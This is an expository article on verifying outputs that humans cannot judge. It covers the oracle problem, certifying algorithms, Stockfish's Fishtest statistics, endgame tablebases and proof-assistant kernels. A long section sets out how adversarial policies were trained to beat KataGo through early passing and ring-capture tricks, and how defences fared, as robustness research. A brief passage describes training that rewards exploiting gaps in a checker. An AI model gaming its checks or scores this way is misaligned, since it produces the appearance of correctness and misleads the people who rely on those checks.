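# Engineering verification of systems whose outputs exceed human evaluators' competence

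## Checking an answer that no human could have judged

In engineering, verification means establishing that a system or its output meets a stated requirement. A competent person can often do much of this by inspection. A bookkeeper can look down a column of figures and notice that the total must be wrong, and an electrician can see a wire in the wrong terminal. But inspection does not work for a large class of computer outputs, because the person who receives the answer could not have found it and cannot tell whether it is correct.

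People rely on answers that no human could have judged, mostly with good reason. Chess professionals prepare with engines that would beat any of them. Programmers use compilers, which translate what a person writes into instructions for a processor, and almost never read the resulting instructions. Airlines plan with solvers, which search enormous numbers of possible schedules for one that satisfies every constraint.

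Mathematicians met the same situation in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of the company's internal systems that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with a smooth flow developing a singularity (a point where some quantity grows without limit) in a finite time. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", and James Maynard of Oxford said that readers had so far got very little understanding out of it. Mathematicians nevertheless believe the proof is technically correct. Quanta Magazine traced their confidence to a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can confirm each step of a proof, but still reported the result as subject to further scrutiny.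 One thing left to check in any such case is whether the computer verified the theorem that people had in mind.

### Too good and too long

An output can exceed the people who evaluate it because it is too good or because it is too long.

Some chess moves are too good for people to judge. Computers have worked out perfect play for endings with only a few pieces left. In one of these, rook and knight against two knights, White can force checkmate from a certain position, but doing so takes 262 moves. Players had regarded that ending as generally drawn. A grandmaster who plays through the moves sees no plan in them, and at move 100 could choose no better than a beginner, nor would more time help much.

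Length is a different difficulty. Suppose a computer writes a proof of ten million lines, each of which applies one simple rule to earlier lines. A student could check any single line, but checking them all at ten seconds each would take about fourteen years of full-time work, and a tired reader would miss errors long before the end. A program can check the proof instead, because people know the rule for judging a line in advance and the program can apply it ten million times without tiring.

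No such rule exists for judging a brilliant chess move by itself. People can judge related things, such as whether the player who makes such moves wins, or whether the method that found the move is good. They trust the endgame tables because they can follow the method. The program starts from every position in which Black is in checkmate, marks the positions from which White can give mate at once, then those in which Black cannot avoid reaching one of these, and so on backwards. Each step is simple, although nobody understands the resulting play. Many real outputs fall between a move nobody can understand and a proof too long to read. The Navier–Stokes manuscript, for example, is short enough to read but still hard for specialists to learn from.

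### Specifications, checkers and what they leave to trust

A specification is a precise statement of what a correct output or system must satisfy. For a program that squares numbers, it is one short equation, *o* = *i*², where *i* is the input and *o* is the output. For a program that sorts a list, it needs two conditions: no item in the output may be smaller than the item before it, and the output must contain exactly the items of the input. Without the second condition, the specification would still be precise, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

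A checker is a procedure, usually a program, that accepts or rejects an output against a specification. To judge the checker itself, engineers need some ground truth, meaning a correct answer that they know independently of the system under test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses an idealised ground truth, one that always gives the right answer, to define two properties. A checker is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Either property is easy to get alone. For example, a checker that rejects every output is sound. An incomplete checker rejects some correct outputs, which somebody will probably notice, but an unsound one approves false answers, a flaw engineers call a soundness bug.

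A certificate is extra evidence supplied with an answer so that a simple checker can confirm it. The trusted base of a check is everything that must be correct for the check to be reliable, and it is usually larger than it looks. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues point out in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that even a program mathematically proved correct can give a wrong answer if the processor, operating system or compiler is faulty. The trusted base of a well-designed check is smaller than the program that produced the answer, and more people can examine it closely.

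NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on testing AI, takes its definitions of verification and validation from international quality standards. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it serves its intended use, so the evaluator has to know something about the user and the setting. The program that returns empty lists passes verification against the careless sorting specification but fails validation because nobody can use it to sort anything.

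### The oracle problem

In software testing, an "oracle" is a means of deciding whether an output is correct. In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker examined the common assumption that testers always have one. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if deciding whether its output is correct would take an extraordinary amount of time. She described three ways this happens. People write some programs to find answers they don't already know. Other programs print too much output for anyone to check it all. And sometimes the tester is mistaken about what the program should do, and so compares its output with a wrong expectation.

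Even an ordinary physics simulation can produce answers that no human can judge. Testers now use the term "oracle problem" for the lack of any practical way to tell whether a program's output is right. McConnell and colleagues give a small example. When asked for the smallest *x* that satisfies both *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, version 4.2 of Mathematica, a widely used package for mathematical computation, returned 2, although no number satisfies both. The mistake is obvious with two constraints, but if the same contradiction were hidden among ten thousand, the user would probably accept the answer.

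Weyuker acknowledged that her remedies were partial. A second team can independently write a program for the same task, which she called a pseudo-oracle, and the tester can compare the two programs' outputs. Agreement is some evidence of correctness, but both teams may have misread the same requirement. The tester can also run the program on simple cases with known answers, though the faults may lie in the complicated ones. She also observed that people can often recognise an answer as wrong without knowing the right one, so a tester who cannot confirm that an answer is correct can still catch errors.

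Three decades later, little had changed in industry. Barr and colleagues, who surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, write that most testers have neither a formal specification nor an automatic oracle and must check the system's behaviour by hand. This reliance on a human as the oracle of last resort fails when no human can judge the output.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

For many problems, people can check an answer they could not have found themselves, because checking can take far less work than finding. For example, someone looking for two smaller whole numbers whose product is 2021 might try the primes in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and succeed at the fourteenth, 43. Someone who is told that the answer is 43 × 47 can check it with one multiplication. The check works the same way whether the answer came from a mathematician, a faulty program or a lucky guess. For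 well-chosen numbers of six hundred digits, a computer can multiply the factors almost instantly, but nobody has published a method by which today's computers could find them in a reasonable time.

Suppose a program reports that a hundred-digit number is prime, meaning that its only factors are 1 and itself. The report gives no factors that someone could multiply to check the claim. Anyone who tried to confirm it by testing possible factors would never finish, so without further evidence the only reason to believe it is the program's reputation.

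Further evidence can exist, however. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number has a short certificate. For the small prime 2027 it consists of the number 2 and the factorisation 2026 = 2 × 1013. The checker looks at remainders after division by 2027. It confirms that 2 to the power 2026 leaves remainder 1, and that neither 2 to the power 1013 nor 2 squared does. It follows that the powers of 2 pass through 2026 different remainders before they repeat, and this can happen only if no number from 1 to 2026 shares a factor with 2027, in other words only if 2027 is prime. (The claim that 1013 is prime needs a certificate of its own, and so on down to numbers small enough to recognise.)

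McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm "certifying" if it supplies evidence like this with every output. One of their examples is an extended version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 2021 and 1763 it returns 43 and the multipliers 7 and −8. The checker confirms that 43 divides both numbers and that 7 × 2021 − 8 × 1763 = 43. Any number that divides both 2021 and 1763 must also divide the left-hand side of that equation, and therefore 43, so no common divisor is larger.

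Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, two of the paper's authors, came to this approach after an embarrassing bug in their software library LEDA. The library included a program for deciding whether a network of points and lines can be drawn flat without any lines crossing. The program implemented an algorithm that mathematicians had proved correct, and it had passed tests on a small number of networks. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network for which the program answered no, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They needed some days to find the bug. They concluded that a program answering such a question should give more than a yes or no. The repaired program supplies evidence for a flat layout when one exists, and otherwise identifies a part of the network that cannot be drawn without crossings.

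The user of such a program needs to understand why the certificate settles this answer, but not how the program found it or why a certificate always exists. A person can therefore confirm an answer they could not have produced. Formal proofs work the same way. In *Lean*, Leo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, cites two researchers who settled a problem carrying a $1000 prize by having ChatGPT write a proof that Lean then checked. He writes that "an AI said so" is not mathematics without the verifier.

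Not every problem has answers that are easier to check than to find. McConnell and colleagues counted more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has yet found one. "The best opening move in chess" has an exact meaning, but nobody today could write down a certificate for it. "The wisest energy policy" has no exact meaning, so no certificate could prove that a policy is the wisest.

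### Kinds of check

Engineers have several ways to judge outputs that people cannot judge by looking:

- Scoring by results: let the system act and count the outcomes, as when a chess engine plays a thousand games.
- Checking a certificate: confirm one particular answer from the evidence that comes with it.
- Proving a program correct: show by mathematics, once, that the program meets its specification on every input.
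- Measuring error: compare a numerical result with a known or more precise value.
- Testing for consistency: change the input in a way that has a predictable effect, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

These checks give different degrees of assurance. A thousand games measure how strong an engine is against its opponents, but not whether any single move was right. A certificate settles only the answer it comes with. Consistency tests can expose errors but cannot rule them out. For example, the sines of 10° and 170° are equal, so a program that returns different values for them is faulty, but a program that returns zero for every angle passes. Measuring error is also difficult, because it requires a value to compare against. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes an international definition of accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being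 true". Where nobody knows the true value, somebody has to decide which value to accept, and that value often comes from another computation.

### When the checker becomes the score

A checker can also shape the system whose outputs it judges. Training runs a learning system on many tasks, scores each output, and adjusts the system's many internal values so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If a checker supplies the scores, training pushes the system towards whatever the checker accepts, whether or not it is correct.

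If the checker is sound and the specification is good, the system can usefully train on problems whose answers nobody knows. But under the careless sorting specification, an empty list gets full marks and is much easier to produce than a sorted one, so training may well settle on it. Training can thus reward the system for exploiting a gap that an ordinary programmer might never stumble into.

This matters for an argument about advanced AI that reasons by analogy: because engineers reliably build intricate systems to exact requirements, the complexity of human values need not be a special obstacle. NIST concedes in its plan for a testing standard that evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria. Can the checks that let people rely on moves, proofs and programs beyond their own judgement also establish that an AI system serves human values? They may work only where someone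 has first written down what counts as a correct answer, and nobody has managed to do that for a good life or a fair society.

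## Chess and Go programs stronger than any human

Stockfish, a free chess engine, plays far better than any of the volunteers who develop it. They cannot tell by looking at one of its moves whether another would have been better, but they can tell who won. The rules of chess define checkmate and every kind of draw exactly, and a short program can apply them, so the result of a game has a complete specification even though nobody has written one for a good move.

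Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described this kind of knowledge in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and plays too weakly to tell them from those of a lesser grandmaster, so he would guess the same next move for either man. He does predict that Kasparov would win a game between the two. His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He has no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

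In *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a coin fits the same description. Nobody can predict one toss, but anyone can predict that about half of a long run of tosses will be heads, and a coin is not intelligent. The objection shows that unpredictable steps with a predictable total are not enough to show intelligence. But a driver who meets a closed road finds another way, whereas ten heads in a row don't make the next toss more likely to be tails. Believing that Kasparov will win means believing that he will cope with whatever his opponent tries, and a list of past results is only indirect evidence for that.

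### Ratings and expected scores

Arpad Elo, an American physicist, gave chess players a way to express such a belief as a number. Each player has a rating, and a formula turns the difference *d* between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a player rated 100 Elo points above the opponent, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or 0.64 points per game. A 400-point lead gives 0.91. The formula doesn't account for openings, style or any particular move.

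Real results can depart from the Elo model. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), published by the international chess federation, FIDE, cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments played between 2010 and 2014, in which results did not follow the table of expected scores in FIDE's handbook. In March 2024 FIDE raised ratings below 2000 and left higher ones unchanged, to make ratings match results again.

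A rating also depends on the opponents. Stockfish's developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, especially if a pool includes engines that are weaker but different. This matters little in everyday use, but it is important in the Go case below.

### How Fishtest accepts or rejects a change

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a system that spreads games over many volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a developer submits one idea at a time. The changed version then plays the current version, with each player given ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. If it passes, the two versions play again with six times as much time. Maintainers review the code and can refuse it, but no one judges the moves at any stage.

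Most improvements to a mature engine are tiny. A change worth two Elo points raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.5029, or 29 extra points in ten thousand games, and chance can easily hide a difference of that size. In a sample log in the same guide, 47 per cent of the games were draws, which implies that a single result typically lies about 0.37 from the average. The average of *N* games then has a random error of about 0.37/√*N*, which shrinks to the size of the two-point gain only after some 16,000 games. A match of fixed length would need about 170,000 games to hold the risk of a wrong verdict to 5 per cent in each direction.

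Playing games in pairs reduces the number needed. The engines play each opening twice with colours exchanged, so an opening that favours White helps each of them once. Fishtest records the result of the pair, which has five possible values from two losses to two wins. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* reports that this method saves a substantial number of games. In the sample log, pairing reduces the typical deviation to about 0.25 per game, and a fixed match would then need about 80,000 games.

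Tests can also be shorter if their length isn't fixed in advance. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces this idea to the Second World War. To compare two designs, a statistician of the time would have told the Navy to fire a set number of rounds, say 1,000, and count the results. Captain Garret Schuyler complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer might see the answer after a few hundred. The mathematician Abraham Wald then developed the sequential probability ratio test to address the problem.

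The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a change gains nothing and that it gains two points. As results come in, Fishtest calculates how much more probable they would be under the two-point hypothesis than under the no-gain one, and takes the natural logarithm of this ratio. For a long run of games the logarithm is roughly

*L* = *N* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*s* − (*s*₀ + *s*₁)/2) / *v*

where *N* is the number of games, *s* the average score so far, *s*₀ = 0.5 and *s*₁ = 0.5029 the expected scores under the two hypotheses, and *v* the square of the typical deviation, here about 0.06. *L* rises when the average score lies above the midpoint between the hypotheses and falls when it lies below. Fishtest accepts the change if *L* reaches 2.94 and rejects it if *L* falls to −2.94. The limit is the natural logarithm of 19, the ratio of 95 to 5, and it keeps the chance of each kind of error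 at about 5 per cent.

If a change really gains two points, *L* rises by about 0.00007 per game and reaches the upper limit after an average of roughly 40,000 games, half the length of the fixed match. A change worth one point takes longer, about 65,000 games, because *L* then has no average drift and reaches one of the limits only by chance.

The real tests are stricter than this example. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's two hypotheses as gains of 0 and 2 for the fast test, and 0.5 and 2.5 for the slow one. Fishtest measures these in "normalized" Elo, which allows for the variability of results so that a test's expected length does not depend on how many games end in draws. At the variability in the sample log, two normalized points are only about one ordinary point. Detecting a gain that small takes about four times as many games, some 160,000.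 This agrees with Ajedrecista's simulations in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, a computer chess forum thread, where halving the gap between the hypotheses quadrupled the length of the test. A change that gains two ordinary points passes the fast test sooner, after about 60,000 games. Weaker engines need far fewer games because their developers can look for gains of five or ten points at a time.

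In one case from the log, a developer wanted to remove a small calculation from Stockfish's evaluation of positions. For a simplification, the test only has to show that the engine has not become noticeably weaker, so the hypotheses were a loss of 1.75 and a gain of 0.25. The fast test stopped after 38,008 games, with 10,234 wins, 10,021 losses and the rest drawn, and the slow test stopped after 91,232. Altogether, the developers needed 129,240 games to confirm that they could safely remove the calculation.

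Fishtest can also tune numerical parameters inside the engine using only game results, so nobody has to know what the right value is or why it is right. It sets a parameter slightly higher in one copy of the engine and slightly lower in another, has the copies play two games, and moves the parameter a little towards the winner's setting. The adjustments become smaller as more games are played.

Verification here depends on trusting the code that applies the rules, the statistics, and the volunteers' machines, so Fishtest looks for machines whose results deviate suspiciously from the rest. One worthless change in twenty should pass the fast test by chance, and fewer than one in four hundred should pass both tests, so a few will get in if developers try thousands of ideas. Retrying a failed idea gives it more chances to pass by luck, and the guide lets developers combine at most two failed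 changes into a new test.

### Endgame tables as ground truth

For positions with few pieces, chess players have endgame tablebases, which are much better than a match result because they list the outcome of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. Tablebases are complete for all positions of up to seven pieces, including kings. As the first section explained, the program that builds a tablebase works backwards from checkmate and marks the positions from which White can force mate, until it finds no more.

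With king and rook against king, White never needs more than 16 moves to force checkmate in a winning position. Any position still unmarked when the program finishes is a draw. If Black can capture the rook, the program looks up the resulting position in the table for two bare kings, where every position is a draw. Larger tables depend on smaller ones in the same way.

An endgame tablebase is ground truth and does not depend on any engine's evaluation. It is also easy to check, because each entry only has to agree with its neighbours. If the table lists a position as a win in twelve moves, some move must lead to a position where every reply allows a win in eleven or fewer. If it lists a draw, the player to move must either be in stalemate or have a move that keeps the draw and none that wins. If every entry passes this check, the whole table is correct, because a player who follows it from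 a winning position gets closer to checkmate with every move, and one who follows it from a drawn position can always avoid losing. The check needs the move counts. If the table recorded only wins, draws and losses, a set of drawn positions that lead to one another in a circle could all be listed as wins, and the checker would find nothing wrong.

This check leaves one major assumption, that the code for the rules of chess is correct. If the same faulty code for en passant, a special pawn capture, goes into both the generator and the checker, they will agree on wrong answers. Several programmers have written generators independently, so anyone can compare their tables. For some small endings, the computer scientist Joe Hurd went further by writing the rules of chess in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and deriving the tables from them. Someone still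 has to confirm that he wrote the rules correctly.

A table's answers also depend on which rules it encodes. Tournament players can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The 262-move win with rook and knight against two knights runs far past that limit before either side captures anything. The table is right that checkmate can be forced if the rule is ignored, but in a tournament the defender could claim a draw. Later tables take the rule into account. Checking the earlier table against its specification would not have exposed the problem, because the specification omitted the rule.

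Comparing engines with the tables reveals errors that match results hide. For example, if two copies of an engine play each other and share a misjudgement, the score between them need not show it. Engines have often judged one side to be far ahead in positions that the tables show to be drawn, typically because the weaker side has an unbreakable defence that becomes clear only after more moves than the engine searches. In 2021 Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller compared the tables with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Without search, it sometimes threw away a win or a draw in endings with only a few pieces. Search removed most of these mistakes, but not all.

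A chess game starts with 32 pieces, far more than endgame tablebases cover. Testers have no answer key for positions outside the tablebases, but they can still look for contradictions, such as different evaluations of a position and its mirror image.

### The attack on KataGo

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far more than chess, so nobody will build a table for the full board. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Programs have beaten the best professionals since 2016. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, became the strongest Go program available to download.

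KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores continuations from that position. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. The network learned almost entirely from games that KataGo played against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a new network to defeat KataGo. The network started from random values and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. They used only the new network's own moves as training data, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal values. When their program searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a network that loses every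 game learns little, they began with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker was winning often enough, they moved on to a later version, and then to KataGo with more search.

The first successful attacker in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so the attacker then passed too and won on points. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5 per cent and its lead at about 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

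This attack is limited as evidence because it depended on a computer Go scoring rule that counts stones left inside the opponent's territory, which human players would normally agree to remove as lost. KataGo arguably lost on a technicality, although it had trained under that rule. The attack also hardly worked once KataGo searched a few dozen positions per move. After the researchers added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

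The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training, and got a very different attacker that did not rely on passing. It induces KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

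The new attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games against ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost to the attacker when using one million. Each position was the last point at which KataGo could still have saved the game, and it chose a losing move in all five.

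The attacker itself is a poor Go player. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it, and it earned only a beginner's rank after playing over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then studied its games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He built a small inner group, let the program surround it, closed in on the ring from outside, and secured enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game. Without computer assistance, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had no connection with. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat virtually any opponent. The computer attacker, trained only on KataGo, also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that the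 best human players almost never beat.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu began starting a small share of the games in KataGo's continuing self-play, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved network, it began winning again, taking nearly half its games with a slightly different version of the attack.

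Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They argue that Go should be a favourable setting for defences because the programs are far above human level, an attacker can only place stones or pass, playing well does not conflict with playing safely, and a person can easily teach a novice to deal with the ring attack.

The table gives their results and those of the original attack. "Search" is the number of visits the attacked program received per move.

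| Program attacked | Kind of attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
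| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a different network design | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one in return. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board, and this rule blocks the recapture. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids, but KataGo still gives up the stones, which would gain it nothing even without the rule.

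In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its attacker in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and the attacker then trained against the hardened KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had already met, at least when it used some search. The ninth version still often lost to the ninth attacker. It also lost to a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used for this KataGo. All of these attackers again used a ring, with the stones inside or around it arranged slightly differently. People hardly notice the difference and find no version harder to counter than another.

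Wu had suggested that the cause was KataGo's convolutional network. It builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it may have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that with enough search it played at the level of the top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The ring attack beat it as well. Since the convolutional design was not responsible, they suspect the cause is that these programs train only by playing against themselves.

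The defences did help. Against the nine-round version, the new attacker's win rate fell to 4 per cent once KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding the attack. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust, though in their experiments the attacking side of the training used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a program plays badly, without training an opponent, and contrasts its speed with the computationally intensive learning and search behind the attack on KataGo. A faster way to find weak points would help attackers as well as defenders.

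### Why the winning record did not show the weakness

KataGo had been in public use for about three years when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against it and used it to analyse games, but as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited either weakness, even though a person can learn to carry out such an attack without a computer's help.

The Elo formula assumes that strength is a single quantity, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. An attacker that scores 97 per cent against KataGo should therefore be rated about 600 points above it. KataGo would beat almost any human who plays normally, so the attacker should too, but novices beat the attacker. These results cannot all fit on one scale. A rating summarises a player's results against a particular group of opponents, and it predicts future results only against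 opponents who play in roughly the same ways.

More games against the same kinds of opponents would not have helped. If KataGo had won 10,000 games in a row against professionals and other programs, a statistician could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its chance of losing the next such game was below about one in 3,300. But that bound would not apply to an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, because such an opponent is not drawn from the same population. Strong players have little reason to build a hopeless-looking group inside a ring of enemy stones, because it loses against a competent opponent.

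Self-play made the gap worse. KataGo's training rewarded winning, and the rules of Go determine the winner, so its specification was correct, unlike the sorting specification that an empty list could satisfy. But KataGo played only against itself. When neither player detects the danger in a ring, neither tries to exploit it, so the games contain few examples from which the network could learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck with a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings.

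Whether a program that a Go expert can beat at will was ever superhuman is mostly a question of how to define the word. KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, so people can rely on it as a sparring partner or to analyze ordinary games, but not to win against a determined attacker. Engineers distinguish between average-case and worst-case performance, and a match score measures only the average case.

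The airport prediction was more demanding than a match score. Yudkowsky based it on what he knew of the driver's aims and abilities, so it covered journeys the driver had never made. Nobody had comparable knowledge of KataGo. People inferred from its wins that it would play well against any opponent, but the wins were evidence only about the kinds of opponent it had already faced.

Go's exact rules made KataGo's misjudgement undeniable once somebody had found it, because the final count showed who had won and anyone could replay the game. Wang and colleagues also needed those rules to find the weakness, since their attacker learned from the result of each game. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended uses than in a self-contained game like Go. If no rule settles a task's result, researchers looking for a weakness also have no score to train an attacker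 on.

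## Proof assistants and their small kernels

A mathematical proof covers every case its theorem describes, including cases nobody has thought of, as long as each step is right, whereas KataGo's winning record covered only the kinds of opponent it had already met. Mathematicians use proof assistants to help find the steps of a proof and to check them. The parts of a proof assistant that help find steps are large, change constantly and contain many bugs. To keep those bugs from producing false theorems, designers allow only one small part of the program, the kernel, to accept a proof. According to slides from ITP School 2023, a course on interactive theorem provers (another name for proof assistants), a prover is much more reliable if its correctness depends on only a small amount of code.

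### The LCF design and the de Bruijn criterion

Several current proof assistants, including HOL Light, copy the design of LCF, which Robin Milner and his colleagues built in the 1970s. HOL Light's programming language lets a programmer define a new type of value and restrict which functions can create it, and HOL Light uses this to define a type for theorems. Any code in the system can store or print a theorem, but only the functions in the kernel can create one, and each of these carries out one rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems *p* = *q* and *p* and returns the theorem *q*. It first checks that the left side of the equation matches the other theorem, and stops with an error if they differ.

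HOL Light has ten rules of this kind, and its users build everything else on top of them. A user's program for proving inequalities automatically may run forever or give up on easy cases, but it can only obtain a theorem by calling the kernel's functions, so its bugs cannot lead to a false theorem. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) describes the kernel as a safety net for all the code outside it.

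An LCF system normally keeps the theorem and discards the steps that led to it, so anyone who distrusts the result has to run the system again and trust the same kernel. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn wanted proof assistants to write out the complete proof, so that sceptics could check it with a separate program simple enough to write themselves. This requirement is now called the de Bruijn criterion. A stored proof is a certificate, like a factorisation used to show that 2027 is prime. Rocq, formerly called Coq, follows both ideas, since it has an LCF-style kernel and can also export its proofs to a separate checker.

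### What the kernel checks in a one-line proof

Take the statement that if *A* and *B* are both true, then *B* and *A* are both true. A mathematician working in Lean might type a single command and let an automatic procedure find the proof. The large part of Lean that handles such commands turns this one into an expression, and only the expression reaches the kernel:

`fun (h : A ∧ B) => And.intro h.right h.left`

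The sign ∧ means "and". Lean treats a statement as a type, which is a label for a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object with that label. The kernel works out the type of the expression piece by piece:

1. The name *h* stands for any proof of *A* ∧ *B*.
2. *h.right* is therefore a proof of *B*, and *h.left* a proof of *A*.
3. *And.intro* joins a proof of one statement and a proof of another into a proof of both, in the order given. Here it joins *B* and *A*, so the result is a proof of *B* ∧ *A*.
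4. The whole expression turns any proof of *A* ∧ *B* into a proof of *B* ∧ *A*, and this is what "if *A* and *B*, then *B* and *A*" means.

The kernel then compares the type it computed with the stated theorem and accepts the proof because they match. If the proof had put *h.left* before *h.right*, the kernel would have computed *A* ∧ *B* in step 3 and rejected the proof because that type differs from the theorem.

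Some proofs also require the kernel to calculate. To check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, Lean's kernel evaluates both sides and checks whether they have the same value. The kernel must therefore run functions and make sure that they finish, because a definition that loops forever could be used to prove anything. Users can also define new types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For each new type, the kernel generates the rule for reasoning about it by induction. Calculating and handling new types take up much of the code in Lean's kernel and in Rocq's.

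HOL Light's kernel does almost none of this, so it is smaller. Adams counted about 900 lines for its logical core, or 2,300 with the code that reads and prints formulas. For Rocq he counted about 11,500 lines in one language and 1,600 in another, or nearly 47,000 with the supporting code. Lean's kernel has several thousand lines of C++. A determined reader could get through 900 lines in a few days, but Adams says very few people fully understand Rocq's kernel.

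### Two proofs that referees could not finish

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Mathematicians have good reason to be wary of its proofs, since a false one went unnoticed for eleven years in the nineteenth century. The first correct proof, in 1976, relied on a computer to work through a long list of cases, and the shorter version of 1996 still needed 2,500 lines of code and 43 pages of text. Referees could read the text, but they could not confirm by reading that the program had handled every case correctly.

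In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a complete proof of the four color theorem in Coq, about 50,000 lines long. He wrote the case-checking programs in Coq's own language, proved that their answers established what the argument needed, and had the kernel run them, so nobody has to trust a separate program. But the proof relies on the kernel's ability to run programs, which systems like HOL Light lack.

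The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which has a density of about 74 per cent. Tom Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of 300 pages of text and about 40,000 lines of code. After five years the referees had found no error, but would say only that they were "99% certain". Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture in a proof assistant. He divided the text into about 700 lemmas, offered a cash bounty for each, and reran every proof that contributors sent him. The project ended in 2014 after about twenty person-years of work. The work revealed small errors in the original proof, none of which affected the result.

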